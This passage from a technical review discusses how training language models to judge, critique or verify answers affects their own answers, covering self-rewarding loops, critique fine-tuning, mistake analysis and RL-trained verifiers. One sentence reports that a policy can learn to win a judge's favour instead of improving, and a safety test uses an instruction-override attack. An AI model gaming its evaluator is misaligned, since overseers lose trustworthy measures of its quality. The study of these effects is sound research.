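This effect is direct, since no trained judge chose any of the data, and it was measured by human raters. Chain of Hindsight also beat the other methods at identifying the preferred dialogue in a pair, so writing and evaluation improved together. However, the smallest models did slightly worse with it than with SFT, and the advantage appeared only at larger sizes. Liu and colleagues tested no models larger than those of early 2023, and a current model may already have learned most of what these pairs could add.

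### Writing practice can improve judgment

Lee and colleagues' experiments gave clearer evidence that learning to write answers improves judging than that learning to judge improves writing. A model trained only on the comparisons in HH-Helpful reached a judgment accuracy of 66.49%, hardly better than an ordinary reward model's 66.11%. Adding SFT on the preferred answers from the same base part of the dataset raised accuracy to 68.32%. This made the model the best judge of the three, although its own answers had a win rate of only 5.78%. Adding the online answers as well lowered accuracy to 67.84%, perhaps because those answers differ in style from the ones in the test pairs.

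The effect may grow with model size. At 13 billion parameters, the judge-augmented model reached 72.13%, and a reward model of the same size reached 66.86%. At 7 billion, the gap was under two points. Part of either gap may come from judging in text instead of with a numerical score, since the 13-billion comparison includes no judge trained without SFT.

Similarly, Yuan and colleagues found that their model's agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% over two rounds of preference training with no new evaluation examples. They suggest that as a model gets better at following instructions, it also gets better at following the instruction to evaluate. In *CompassJudger-2*, however, removing the general instruction data had little effect on judging. More practice probably helps less when a model already follows instructions well.

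The wording of the judging prompt can matter more than any of this. The plain SFT model ordered 65.1% of answer pairs correctly with Yuan and colleagues' own scoring prompt, which adds up points for separate merits, but only 26.6% with another published prompt, which describes five levels of quality. The second result is below chance, so equal scores presumably count as errors. Some of the gain from evaluation data may therefore come from the model learning to spread its scores out, as well as from learning to recognise better answers.

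### What the judge adds when it labels new answers

The judge-augmented model at first writes worse answers than a model trained with plain SFT, but it writes much better ones after DPO training on its own judgments. A frozen copy of the model makes these judgments by choosing between answers written by the model being trained.

| Starting model | Further training on HH-Helpful | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench |
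|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 24.75% | 4.63 |
| SFT | DPO on the dataset's pairs | 35.14% | 4.73 |
| SFT | RLHF with a reward model | 33.46% | 4.29 |
| Judge-augmented | None | 20.26% | 4.19 |
| Judge-augmented | The dataset's pairs | 28.57% | 4.68 |
| Judge-augmented | Own judgments, answers sampled before training | 32.03% | 4.59 |
| Judge-augmented | Own judgments, answers sampled during training | 44.88% | 4.80 |

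The last two rows use the same judge but differ in when the policy writes the answers. Fresh answers account for 12.9 points, so much of the success comes from on-policy training rather than the judge's skill. The comparison with RLHF changes both the training algorithm and the evaluator, and no run uses a reward model to pick the winners for on-policy DPO. The reward model might have done nearly as well, since its accuracy is within two points of the judge's. The combined model's clearer advantage is that training needs two models in memory, whereas RLHF needs three by Lee and colleagues' count.

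The judge can also select answers after training. The model writes 16 answers and runs a knockout tournament among them, which takes 15 comparisons. On UltraFeedback, this raised the win rate of the model with overall judgments from 80.75% to 84.47%, and that of the model with principles and rationales from 79.98% to 88.39%. The second model had written worse answers after SFT, but with 16 answers to choose from, its better judgment more than made up for this. Without the tournament, however, the whole self-judging procedure gained almost nothing in win rate on this dataset over DPO on the dataset's pairs, which scored 80.25%.

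Self-rewarding training works in rounds. The model writes four answers to each new prompt and scores each one three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores form a preference pair, and DPO trains the next version on all the pairs. After one round, the new model beat its predecessor in 55.5% of comparisons and lost in 11.7%. After a second round, the newest model beat the previous one in 47.7% and lost in 12.5%.

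Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop starting from the model trained without evaluation data, and it improved much less. Its scores were often in the wrong format or clustered at 4 out of 5, and answers with equal scores can't form a pair. The first round produced 541 usable pairs, compared with 3,964 for the model trained with evaluation data, and the second produced 429, compared with 6,942. So the 1,630 evaluation examples, which had not directly improved the model's answers, helped once the model labelled its own data. The experiment can't separate the effect of better labels from the effect of having more of them.

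The judge's scores improved the model only when training included the worse answer in each pair. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned on the SFT data plus 11,254 answers that the judge had scored as perfect, the new model won 29% of comparisons with the plain SFT model and lost 30%. DPO on pairs from the same judge worked well.

Yu and colleagues measured the indirect effect more cleanly by training the same policy with two different judges. The policy wrote 16 answers per prompt, a judge chose the two best and two worst by tournament, and DPO trained the policy on the result. AlignBench scores rose from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o as judge and to 7.60 with their own judge. GPT-4o also graded the final answers, which if anything should have favoured the policy trained on its labels. The difference between the judges may be smaller than these scores suggest, because their judge led GPT-4o by only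 0.02 on the language component and 0.11 on the reasoning component. The published averages are also lower than both components, which suggests an error.

A judge can also help a policy that receives no further training. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a judge reads a frozen policy's answer and suggests improvements, and the policy revises it once. Scores from an independent grader rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points, and one of the two judges was more useful than the other in every matched comparison. When the judges instead guided a search over candidate answers to science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 36.5 to as much as 46.3 with one judge and 48.9 with the other. None of these gains can be a direct effect, because the policy's parameters never changed.

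### Length bias in the evaluators

Most of these win rates come from GPT-4, and language-model judges tend to rate longer answers higher. That could distort the direct comparison against the judgment task. If training on one-letter replies makes a model's answers shorter, GPT-4 may rate them lower even when the content is as good, and the recovery with rationales would then come partly from longer answers. Lee and colleagues report answer lengths for their models after self-training, but not for the SFT models in this comparison.

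For self-training, the bias works in the opposite direction. In the self-rewarding experiments, average answer length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then to 2,552, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% to 20.44%. That win rate is not adjusted for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed. They also compared answers to 50 instructions themselves, without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred the later versions. But on tests with fixed answers, accuracy fell between the first and third versions, from 60.27% to 57.70% on GSM8K and from 57.51% to 53.13% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The model probably did write answers that people liked better, but the doubled win rate overstates the improvement.

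Lee and colleagues built a preference for length into their UltraFeedback judges by labelling the longer answer as better when two answers had the same mean rating. A sample from their HH-Helpful models shows the risk of preferring longer answers. When asked to name Chris Tucker's first film, one baseline answered in a sentence. The self-judging model wrote a paragraph about his career that called the comedy *Rush Hour* a drama, and Lee and colleagues present this reply as more informative. Principles and rationales seem to help, since the model that had them chose shorter and less repetitive answers in its tournaments.

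When one model is both writer and judge, such preferences can build up from round to round, a danger that the survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) also notes. More generally, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a policy trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to get favorable verdicts instead of writing better answers.

Length is harder to correct for than position. Swapping the order of two answers is easy, but no simple operation changes an answer's length without affecting its quality. Yu and colleagues balanced their training pairs so that the better answer was equally likely to be the longer or the shorter one. *FairJudge* (2026) explicitly aims to train judges to resist the effects of order, length and formatting. Length bias persists in recent judges, however. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented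 Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter judge of text and images on existing preference pairs, and the judge got 23.85% of the length-bias tests right. Adding specially generated training data raised that to 38.14%. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same additional data scored lower, at 34.22%.

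## Does supervised training on critiques and correctness checks teach more than choosing an answer?

A model that learns to choose between two answers gets very little information from each example. If both labels are equally common, a label carries at most one bit, however long the answers are. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, make the same point about human feedback, where people often spend several minutes on a comparison that yields a single bit. A critique gives the model much more text to learn from. For the bleach question, the targets might look like this:

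| Task | Input | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment | The question, the chlorine warning as answer 1, the falsehood as answer 2 | 1 |
| Verification | The question and the falsehood | No |
| Critique | The question and the falsehood | This is wrong and dangerous. Vinegar is an acid, and acid makes bleach release chlorine gas, which can damage the lungs. The answer should tell the user not to mix them. |

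A model that assigns probability 0.5 to the target "1" has a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit. The critique has about 37 tokens, so if the mean loss starts at 1 nat per token, the total loss starts at 37 nats, or 53 bits.

Only some of those bits concern the quality of the answer. Others reflect the critic's wording or teach chemistry that the model could also learn by imitating the chlorine warning. A critique of a wrong answer often contains much of the right one, so a fair test of training on critiques compares it with SFT on good answers from the same source.

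### Critique Fine-Tuning

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, make the boldest claim for critiques, which is that they can replace SFT on answers altogether. Their method puts a question x and an answer y of uncertain quality in the prompt and trains the model to write GPT-4o's critique c of that answer:

L_CFT = -log P_θ(c | x, y)

The loss covers only the critique. At test time the model answers questions without writing critiques, so any gain is a direct effect of the training.

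Most of the experiments use WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational and quiz websites, about two-thirds of it mathematics. Language models extracted and tidied the answers, but nobody verified them. Wang and colleagues put the error rate in their sample at over 50%, although GPT-4o marked about 56% of the answers it critiqued as correct. They made four training sets of 50,000 examples each and trained three 7-billion-parameter base models for one epoch on each set. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K's school problems to AIME 2024's competition problems.

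| Training | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| SFT on the original answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| SFT on answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| SFT on GPT-4o's answers | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o's critiques of the original answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on critiques beat the best SFT version by 3.5, 10.4 and 6.7 points, the reported advantage of 4 to 10%. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points, and the researchers chose each checkpoint by its score on problems from MATH, one of the six benchmarks. Neither the small size of AIME nor the checkpoint selection seems likely to explain gaps this large.

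SFT is a weak baseline here, though. Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate the original answers nearly halved its average score, and even imitating GPT-4o's answers left the average slightly below the base model's. The model had already learned a good deal of mathematics in pretraining, and imitating other solutions apparently damaged some of it. Critique training may do less damage because the model never has to imitate a solution, but that can't fully explain its advantage, since it also raised the average 11 points above the base model's.

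The benefit extended beyond mathematics to MT-Bench, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 6.49 after critique training and 5.38 after SFT on GPT-4o's answers. On IFEval, the two versions differed by only one point.

Critique training also took little compute. On five mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 50.2% after 8 GPU-hours, close to the 50.9% that a reinforcement learning pipeline called SimpleRL reached after 1,152 GPU-hours. The 8 GPU-hours don't include the compute used to generate 50,000 critiques with GPT-4o.

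### Is the gain distillation from GPT-4o?

Training on GPT-4o's critiques helped all three base models more than training on its answers to the same questions. This rules out the simplest distillation explanation, that the models improved only because they were trained on a stronger model's output. Length doesn't explain the difference either. When Wang and colleagues kept only critique examples about as long as ordinary SFT examples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still averaged 55.2%, compared with 50.4% for SFT on GPT-4o's answers.

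The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the teacher, scored 81.1% on MATH and 47.5% on AMC 2023, while its student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 80.2% and 67.5% after critique training. The student did better on AMC 2023, so it can't have got all of its skill at competition problems by copying GPT-4o.

The critic's quality still matters. When the smaller GPT-4o-mini wrote the critiques, the average fell from 57.1% to 52.0%. Wang and colleagues compare this result with SFT on the verified answers, which it beats by 11.6 points, but it beats SFT on GPT-4o's answers by only 1.6 points. That 1.6-point lead comes mainly from two benchmarks, and on one of them, AIME 2024, the difference is two problems. On GSM8K, the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's critiques scored 5.5 points lower than the one trained on GPT-4o's answers. The fair comparison would be with SFT on GPT-4o-mini's own answers, which Wang and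 colleagues don't include.

The source of the criticised answers made less difference. When GPT-4o criticised solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model being trained, the trained model averaged 55.1%, two points less than with WebInstruct's answers. But GPT-4o still wrote the critiques, and the main ablations don't include training the student on its own critiques. Wang and colleagues tried self-critique at test time, with the model criticising and revising its answers. It did worse than answering directly, because the model missed real errors and objected to correct solutions. Critiques like these would probably make poor training data. About 20% of the 50 GPT-4o critiques that the group inspected also contained mistakes.

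The self-rewarding experiments of Yuan and colleagues come closer to a test without a teacher, because their model learned from its own evaluations. This training raised its GSM8K score but did not improve its open-ended answers. For mathematics, the most plausible reading is that training on a strong model's critiques distils it more efficiently than training on its answers. It is still unclear how much a model would gain from critiques without a stronger teacher.

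### Critiques added to ordinary answers

These runs train on critiques instead of answers, so they don't show what critiques would add as an auxiliary signal. One ablation on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes closer to testing this, using 50,000 high-quality answers from AceMath, a separate mathematics dataset.

| Training data | Average on the six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| AceMath answers | 49.7% |
| Critiques, then AceMath answers in a second stage | 51.6% |
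| Critiques and AceMath answers mixed | 54.8% |
| Critiques alone | 57.1% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that adding answers to the critiques made the model worse, and suggest that the two objectives conflict. For a developer who needs SFT anyway, the relevant baseline is the first row, and adding critiques to it raised accuracy by 5.1 points. But the mixed run had twice as many examples, and half of them came from GPT-4o. Measuring how much of the gain is due to critiques would require a control that adds 50,000 GPT-4o answers instead of the critiques.

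Most of the advantage of critique training disappeared when SFT on answers followed it, so developers who plan to use both should probably mix them.

### Correctness checks with a fixed reply

A correctness check does not include a critique written by a teacher. In *VeriThinker*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before answering, on about 340,000 mathematics questions with worked solutions. The target for a correct solution is always "Yes, I'm sure that every step is absolutely correct." For an incorrect one, it is a fixed sentence that begins with "No" and mentions possible mistakes. Because there are only two possible targets, each example carries one bit of information, as in a judgment task.

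The purpose was to shorten the models' reasoning. These models often recheck steps that were already right, and Chen and colleagues suspected this was because the models couldn't tell right steps from wrong ones. The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks and includes SFT on artificially shortened solutions for comparison.

| Model | Tokens of reasoning, before and after | Accuracy, before and after | Accuracy after SFT on short solutions |
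|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10,407 → 7,264 | 62.3% → 64.0% | 57.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9,554 → 6,327 | 71.2% → 74.3% | 64.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 10,928 → 8,265 | 55.1% → 55.5% | 46.2% |

Reasoning became 24% to 34% shorter. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 points in three of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the averages rose. SFT on short solutions cut a similar number of tokens but lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points.

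The wording of the target didn't matter. Chen and colleagues retrained the 7B model with the two replies swapped, so that it called correct solutions wrong, then with the single tokens "Yes" and "No", and then with "North" and "South". Each time, its reasoning became much shorter with no loss of accuracy. This didn't happen when the replies were assigned at random. The model therefore has to learn to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, but not which group is which.

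In another test, the researchers cut 50 correct solutions just before the first "Wait", the word these models typically use to start a recheck, and measured how likely each model was to write it. Training on correctness checks and SFT on short solutions both made "Wait" much less likely. The researchers then inserted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 × 7 = 27. The model trained on checks was then about 1% more likely than the original model to write "Wait", but the SFT model was still much less likely to, so SFT had reduced rechecking whether or not there was a mistake.

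Training on correctness checks also seems to help models that don't write long chains of reasoning. Three such models gained 1.6 to 3.2 points on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, and 0.5 to 1.1 points on GSM8K, while their answers stayed about the same length. The gains are small but appear in all six comparisons. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning to verify directs a model's attention to the steps that determine whether a solution is right.

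In contrast, training on one-letter judgments lowered the quality of written answers in the study by Lee and colleagues. The starting point may explain the difference. Lee and colleagues trained every parameter of a pretrained model that was still learning to answer questions. The models in *VeriThinker* could already solve problems, and the method trained only a small set of added parameters. Mathematics also has correct answers, so a correctness label is much less ambiguous than a preference between two chat replies.

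The trained models are less impressive as verifiers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 95.6% of GSM8K problems, so a verifier that accepted every one of its solutions would be about 95.6% accurate. The three trained verifiers were 93.9% to 95.5% accurate. They did catch some errors, since about 98% of the solutions they accepted were correct. On the harder MATH500, they were 2 to 6 points more accurate than a verifier that accepted every solution.

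Even an imperfect verifier can be useful if its mistakes only waste time. In one set-up, a fast model drafts a solution and the trained model checks it, solving the problem itself only if it rejects the draft. With the 7B reasoning model as checker, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 92.8% to 96.1%, and the system ran seven times as fast. On MATH500 it ran four times as fast, but accuracy fell from 94.0% to 93.4%. The GSM8K accuracy gain is mostly indirect, because the fast model wrote most of the answers.

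### Analysing harmful answers

For safety, there is evidence that critiques help when a developer adds them to SFT, even without a stronger critic. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gaining Wisdom from Setbacks*, had a model produce harmful answers, explain what was wrong with them, and learn from the explanations. On the bleach question, their method would work like this:

1. A prompt that asks for a harmful answer leads the model to write "Yes, the two are safe to combine."
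2. A second prompt asks why this answer is potentially harmful, and the model explains that the mixture releases chlorine gas.
3. The explanation becomes a training target, but the training prompt asks only for a critique of the answer's quality, with no hint that the answer is harmful.
4. After training, a reminder in the prompt tells the model to be harmless.

The harmful answer appears only in the prompt, so the model isn't trained to write it. The third step removes the hint, so the model has to identify the harm without it. When Chen and colleagues left the hint in, using harmful answers from an existing dataset, the share of harmless answers fell from 71.0% to 67.4%.

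The researchers trained Alpaca on 10,260 requests about harmful topics, each with a harmless answer, and on 52,000 ordinary instructions. GPT-4 graded the results, and human annotators checked its grades. The test sets contain 1,523 harmful requests and 805 ordinary ones.

| Training of Alpaca | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Helpfulness on ordinary requests, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alpaca | 52.5% | 6.21 |
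| SFT | 63.0% | 6.27 |
| RLHF | 64.1% | 6.30 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 65.7% | 6.28 |
| SFT and Alpaca's analyses, written with the hint | 72.4% | 6.38 |
| SFT and Alpaca's analyses, written without the hint | 63.3% | 6.30 |
| SFT and GPT-3.5's analyses | 74.1% | 6.31 |

Adding Alpaca's own analyses to SFT raised the share of harmless responses by 9.4 points, and ordinary helpfulness rose slightly. Helpfulness on the harmful requests also rose, from 5.30 to 5.39, so the model didn't become more harmless by refusing to say anything useful. GPT-3.5's analyses were only 1.7 points better than Alpaca's, so most of the benefit here did not depend on a stronger teacher.

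The run without the hint is the most informative control. Its training data also includes Alpaca's analyses of its own harmful answers, but Alpaca wrote them without being told that the answers were harmful. The result was almost the same as for plain SFT, so adding more text about answers isn't enough, and the critique has to find the fault. The control also makes it unlikely that the reminder at test time explains the gain, since the ablations use the same settings as the main experiment. However, the hint brings in outside information, because it tells Alpaca which answers are harmful.

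When Chen and colleagues used two analyses for each harmful request instead of one, the share of harmless responses fell to 71.2%. One analysis covered Alpaca's harmful answer and the other covered the dataset's. They suggest that the two analyses may conflict.

They also tested ChatGLM-6B, which had already had safety training, on an attack that tells the model to ignore its original instructions and produce something harmful. Its answers were harmless 77.2% of the time after SFT, 82.4% after Chain of Hindsight and 85.3% after mistake analysis. The test has only 136 questions, so the difference between mistake analysis and Chain of Hindsight is four answers.

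To explain why analysing answers should improve writing them, Chen and colleagues appeal to Bayes' theorem. With T for the label "harmless",

P(y | x, T) ∝ P(T | x, y) · P(y | x)

The first factor on the right is the model's ability to recognise a harmless answer, and the second is its ordinary tendency to write that answer. Suppose a model can give only the three bleach answers, with probabilities of 0.2 for the warning, 0.5 for the evasion and 0.3 for the falsehood, and it rates their probabilities of being harmless at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.05. When asked for a harmless answer, it should give the falsehood about 2% of the time instead of 30%. Improving the model's ability to recognise harmless answers would therefore make its responses to such requests safer, even if P(y | x) did not change.

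The theorem applies if all three probabilities belong to one consistent distribution, and SFT doesn't force a network's written judgments to agree with the text it generates when answering. The safety results suggest that enough of the judgment carries over to those answers to be useful, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### OpenAI's joint training and the use of critiques for revision

Before these experiments, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI had trained models jointly to answer and criticise. Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a text, and they used SFT to train the same model to write summaries, classify them as flawed or not, criticise them, classify critiques as helpful or not, and revise the summaries. The training data for this task contained about 6,200 summaries, 31,000 yes-or-no labels for flaws, 15,000 critiques, 42,000 labels for the helpfulness of critiques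 and 14,000 revisions.

The critiques were meant to help people evaluate answers. People who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries. In deliberately misleading summaries, they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. The experiments measure how useful the critiques were, so they don't show whether learning to write them improved the model's first summaries.

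The critiques improved revised summaries only for large models, and only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, writing several revisions without a critique and keeping the best one seemed to work better.

Saunders and colleagues also compared the model's critiques with its yes-or-no verdicts. They had the model write two summaries, then chose one using either its verdict score or how serious a flaw its critique had identified, as judged by people. Using the verdict score led to better choices, and the gap did not narrow with larger models. On addition and reading comprehension, where a program could check the critiques, using the critiques worked better. A written critique thus holds more information than a verdict, but it can still miss something the verdict reflects. For instance, a careless writing style may affect the verdict even when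 the model cannot name a mistake.

Learning to explain can nevertheless improve the verdict, as it did when Lee and colleagues added rationales to their judgment task.

A critique that reads well may also be of little use to the writer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, scored each critique by how often it led to a revision that a judge model preferred to the original answer. They then trained critics to make high-scoring critiques more probable. With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as critic, GPT-4 preferred the revision in 70.8% of cases before training and 81.1% after. The figure was only 72.3% when the same critic was instead trained with DPO on critiques that a judge model had preferred for their own quality. The models that wrote and revised the answers received no training, so training the critic improved the answers only indirectly. Because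 the score acts as a reward, the method also goes beyond supervised imitation of critiques.

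## What changes when comparison and checking are trained by reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can train a model to judge or critique answers using only the right verdict, whereas supervised training also needs a target text for the model to reproduce. In RL, the model reads a question with one or two answers, writes its own reasoning and ends with a verdict. A program gives a reward if the verdict matches a label. Suppose the model has to check the falsehood about bleach and vinegar. In one attempt, it recalls that acid releases chlorine from bleach and ends with "incorrect". In another, it praises the answer's brevity and ends with "correct". Training makes the first attempt more probable, including the reasoning about chemistry, even though no teacher wrote that reasoning.

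The main studies of this approach use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs. Output i earns a reward r_i, which GRPO turns into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i - mean(r)) / std(r)

If six of eight verdicts are right, and right verdicts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right verdict has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of -1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it in the wrong ones. Clipping stops training from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion, typically about 20%. If all eight verdicts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

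A right-or-wrong verdict still carries at most one bit of information, like a one-letter label in SFT. But the update applies to all the reasoning that led to the verdict, and because the model wrote that reasoning itself, training doesn't make it imitate unfamiliar text.

### Practice at checking instead of solving

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested whether training a model to check solutions could replace training it to write them. At each training step, the model wrote eight solutions to each mathematics problem in a batch, and a program compared the final answers with the reference answers. The researchers discarded malformed and overlong solutions, along with every solution to a problem the model never solved. From the rest they drew 128 solutions to a wide range of problems, half of them correct so that the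 model couldn't earn most of the reward by accepting every solution. The model then judged whether each solution was correct, and the researchers used GRPO to reward it only for correct verdicts, not for solving problems.

For comparison, the group trained the same models with ordinary RL to solve the problems. Both training runs lasted 1,000 steps and started from Qwen2.5 chat models, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. The last three rows show results for combining the two tasks.

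| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both, mixed in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of checking, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Phases of solving and checking in alternation | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Models trained only to check solutions solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them. At 7B, their solutions were also shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens compared with 4,458 after training on solving. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that recognises its errors can skip pointless rechecking. To test this, they took 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions, and asked each model to continue. The model trained on checking recovered far more often than the untrained model, while the model trained on solving did only slightly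 better.

The main comparison leaves out the models' scores before training, so it's hard to say how much either kind of training improved them. It's also unclear whether training on checking made solutions shorter or training on solving made them longer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue in a critique of recent RL results that a trained model should at least beat its untrained version with a good prompt. A separate test of the 1.5B model, which takes the most common answer from 32 attempts, does include the untrained version. On MATH500, the untrained model scored 52.2%, compared with 54.2% after training on solving and 55.2% after training on checking. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the scores were 22.4%, 23.4% and 25.8%. Both kinds of training seem to help, but matching the gain from solving is a modest achievement if that gain is only one or two points.

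Judgment improved more clearly. When the models judged solutions by a different model, training on checking raised their accuracy from 45.6% to 62.3% at 1.5B, from 59.8% to 65.7% at 3B, and from 64.5% to 69.5% at 7B. Training on solving also raised judgment accuracy at 7B, to 68.8%, so the counterpart to the paper's title claim, that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to check, fails at that size.

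The 7B averages also obscure a sharp drop on AIME 2025, from 18.1% for the model trained on solving to 11.7% for the one trained on checking. The 3B score fell too, from 8.1% to 6.3%. Shorter reasoning alone may not explain the 7B drop. The 7B model trained on checking used less than a quarter as many tokens on both AIME 2025 (1,369 per problem instead of 6,397) and AIME 2024, where its score rose from 16.3% to 19.4%. AIME 2025 is the only one of the six benchmarks that appeared after Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, so the models can't have seen its problems in pretraining. With 30 problems in each competition, the difference between the 2024 and 2025 results could still be chance.

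### Why the schedule may matter

Alternating between solving and checking gave the best result at 1.5B and 7B. The model practises solving for several steps, then practises checking the solutions it has just written. At 7B, alternation raised the average by 1.4 points over solving alone and kept most of the AIME 2025 score, at 17.7%. Mixing the tasks in every step lowered the average by 1.7 points and reduced the AIME 2025 score to 9.8%.

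When a training step mixes two tasks, their gradients add up to a single update. As with supervised judgment tasks, averaging the loss over tokens gives longer outputs more weight, so the effective mixing weight shifts as output lengths change during training. Training the tasks in separate phases gives each its own updates. Chen and colleagues argue that when other methods mix solving and checking, solving dominates and the model benefits little from checking.

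The paper's own 7B results don't fit that explanation well. If solving had dominated, the mixed model should resemble the one trained only on solving. But on AMC 2023 it scored 59.2%, close to the 59.7% of the model trained only on checking and well below the 65.3% of the model trained only on solving. Its scores on MATH500, OlympiadBench and AIME 2025 were also closer to the checking model's. The two gradients may conflict in some other way, but no experiment measures this.

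Equal numbers of steps don't mean equal compute either, because checking requires the model to write judgments in addition to the solutions it judges. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this extra computation. Each result also appears to come from a single run, so the differences at 3B, where all the schedules are within a point of each other, are weak evidence about which is best.

### Comparing answers about images

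Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, trained a model on preferences instead of right-or-wrong labels. They used about 40,000 comparisons, each with an image, a question, two answers from different models, and a label from people or a GPT model. The label could also declare a tie. The dataset came with GPT's written reasons for each choice, but the researchers removed them so that the model had to find its own. The reward was

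r = 0.9·r_pref + 0.1·r_format

where r_pref is 1 if the verdict matches the label, and r_format is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its verdict in the required places.

The starting model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 that accepts images. The table averages the published scores on 22 benchmarks that test the model's own answers to questions about images and videos, and on two that test its judgment of other models' answers.

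| Training | Answering | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 61.3 |
| None, with a prompt to reason first | 53.7 | 62.0 |
| SFT on the comparisons, with GPT's reasons | 52.8 | 62.0 |
| RL with a reward for format alone | 54.0 | 62.6 |
| RL on the comparisons | 56.4 | 68.1 |
| RL on 70,000 questions with known answers | 56.7 | 57.2 |
| RL on questions and comparisons, mixed | 55.5 | 64.9 |
| RL on comparisons, then on questions | 56.5 | 62.9 |
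| RL on questions, then on comparisons | 57.5 | 64.9 |

RL on the comparisons improved answering by 3.0 points and judging by 6.8 points. The abstract's figure of 5.7% is a relative gain that also includes the judging benchmarks. RL on a larger set of questions with known answers improved answering slightly more, but made the model a worse judge than before training.

The format and SFT rows matter most here. Rewarding format alone improved answering by 0.6 points, so a tidier habit of reasoning before answering explains only a small part of the improvement. SFT on the same 40,000 comparisons made the answers slightly worse and barely improved the model's judgment. This compares SFT and RL unusually directly, although the two runs also differ in their text, because SFT trained the model to imitate GPT's reasons.

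Wang and colleagues think that comparing answers teaches the model to look at images more carefully, since the worse answer often describes something that isn't there. In support of this, the average score on seven benchmarks of perception and general questions fell from 58.6 to 57.4 with the format reward and rose to 60.7 with the comparisons. Training on text-only comparisons would test the explanation better.

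As before, mixing the tasks gave the worst results among the combined schedules. The best order was answering first and comparing second. Chen and colleagues tried only the opposite order in their two-stage run, so a developer can't assume that comparing should come first. Too much practice at comparing can also hurt. Answering scores peaked after about 350 steps and then fell.

Training also raised scores indirectly, by making the model a better judge of its own answers. The trained model wrote 128 answers to each question on five benchmarks and chose among them in a knockout tournament. A single answer scored 54.9 on average, and the tournament winner scored 64.0. When the untrained model judged the same answers, the winner scored 59.4, so training the judge added 4.6 points.

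### Writing and comparing programs together

V1-PairRL, a method from Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trains one model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. The quantity it maximises is

J = J_gen + λ·J_pair

where the mixing weight λ multiplies the comparison objective. Tests decide whether each program is correct. The model then reads two programs and gives each a score v between 0 and 1, which should be close to 1 for a correct program and close to 0 for an incorrect one. With y as the true value, 1 or 0, each program contributes half of 1 - |v - y| to the reward if v is within 0.2 of y, and nothing otherwise. Scores of 0.9 for a correct program and 0.1 for an incorrect one earn 0.9, while two scores of 0.5 earn nothing.

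The cut-off prevents the model from giving every program a safe middle score. Singh and colleagues also found that if training included pairs of incorrect programs, the model could start writing empty programs, because these are easy to recognise as wrong. They therefore used only pairs with at least one correct program.

V1-PairRL and the baseline both started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a later Qwen model that was already instruction-tuned, and trained on 24,000 programming problems. The baseline trained only on writing programs and produced eight per problem. V1-PairRL produced four programs and four comparisons, so it had half as much training in writing, but it still solved more problems at the first attempt, by 2.9 points on LiveCodeBench v5, 2.7 on LiveCodeBench v6 and 8.7 on CodeContests. Neither model compared programs during these tests, so the gain is a direct effect of adding comparison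 to training. Training the baseline for longer with fewer programs per problem did not close the gap.

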